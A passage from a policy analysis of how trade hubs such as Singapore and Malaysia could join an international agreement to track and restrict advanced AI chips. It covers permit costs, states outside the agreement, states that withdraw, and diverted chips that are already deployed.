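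Staying neutral is a separate problem for hubs, which need to trade with both the United States and China. The Hinrich Foundation's *Three things transshipment ports need to know* describes hubs as caught between American and Chinese controls that both apply outside those countries' borders. An agreement that included both countries would ease this problem. If China stayed out, joining would mean siding with the United States, however the agreement was worded. A hub could still take on a smaller set of duties, such as requiring accurate customs declarations and recording company ownership and serial numbers, which would help any trading partner that had been deceived.

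The objection about trade costs depends mostly on how long permits take. A hub that handled $10 billion of AI servers a year at $200,000 each would have to process 50,000 servers, or about 140 a day, often in large consignments. Each day of delay costs the cloud company with 800 H100s in the earlier example up to $38,400 in lost rent. A permit that took three days would therefore cost it up to 0.6 per cent of the $20 million purchase price, whereas Malaysia's 30-day notice period could cost almost 6 per cent if the company could not plan around it.

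Business lost to a neighbour is harder to measure. If only one port adopts the permits, it may lose cargo to those that do not, so Singapore, Malaysia and their main competitors would have to start on the same date. The agreement would be worth little to any of them until the others had working systems.

### Non-members and chips already delivered

A hub that refuses to join the agreement could become the easiest place to evade it. Members can reduce that risk by refusing to sell the hub chips. Smugglers would then first have to get chips out of a member state, so enforcement in the weakest member would matter more than the hub's own customs service. Cutting off sales works only if the main chip-producing states are members. If China stayed out and exported its own chips, the hub could buy those instead, and refusing to sell it Nvidia's chips would have less effect each year as Chinese chips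 improved.

Non-members could also rent chips in member states. Scher and colleagues would allow this under monitoring and mention a ban only as an option. Allowing it seems wiser at first, because a state that can rent computing power openly has less reason to buy smuggled servers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) likewise advises governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access to large data centres, which would keep the chips where they are easier to track. This would help hubs with big data centres but hurt their small trading companies.

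Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to comply, but that a large number of untracked chips in those states could make restraint impossible. Some governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect. Hubs would see part of this stockpiling in their import records if they were already recording serial numbers.

Membership may not last either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later changes its mind. Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and all large groups of chips to be removed or disabled before it left. A hub that had joined to obtain chips for its data centres would have a strong reason to refuse. If it did, the other members would have to accept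 the loss or respond with sanctions or even force.

Chips already in use are probably a harder problem than new ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The owners of many of the other 4.5 million would probably be easy to find, but about a million chips may remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not always reveal where it is.

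Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, because these need large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 diverted H100-equivalents is right, the chips could be spread over 660 sites of 1,000 each. Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest sites on the first day, those above 1,000 H100s by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. This timetable looks unrealistic for diverted chips, whose owners have already hidden them from one government and may not trust a promise of compensation.

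As old chips wear out, a registry of new ones would cover a growing share of the world's computing power. The risk to a restraint agreement, however, depends on how much a hidden group of chips can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now 1,000 hidden H100s could do what would take 9,000 today, unless the agreement also slowed research.

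Hubs could use existing records to help find these chips. Old invoices, import declarations and bank transfers show who bought servers and where they went next, and the makers can match many of those sales to serial numbers. Investigators could then ask each buyer to produce the machines or explain who has them. Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates could order companies to keep these records now, before any agreement exists, at little cost to honest traders.
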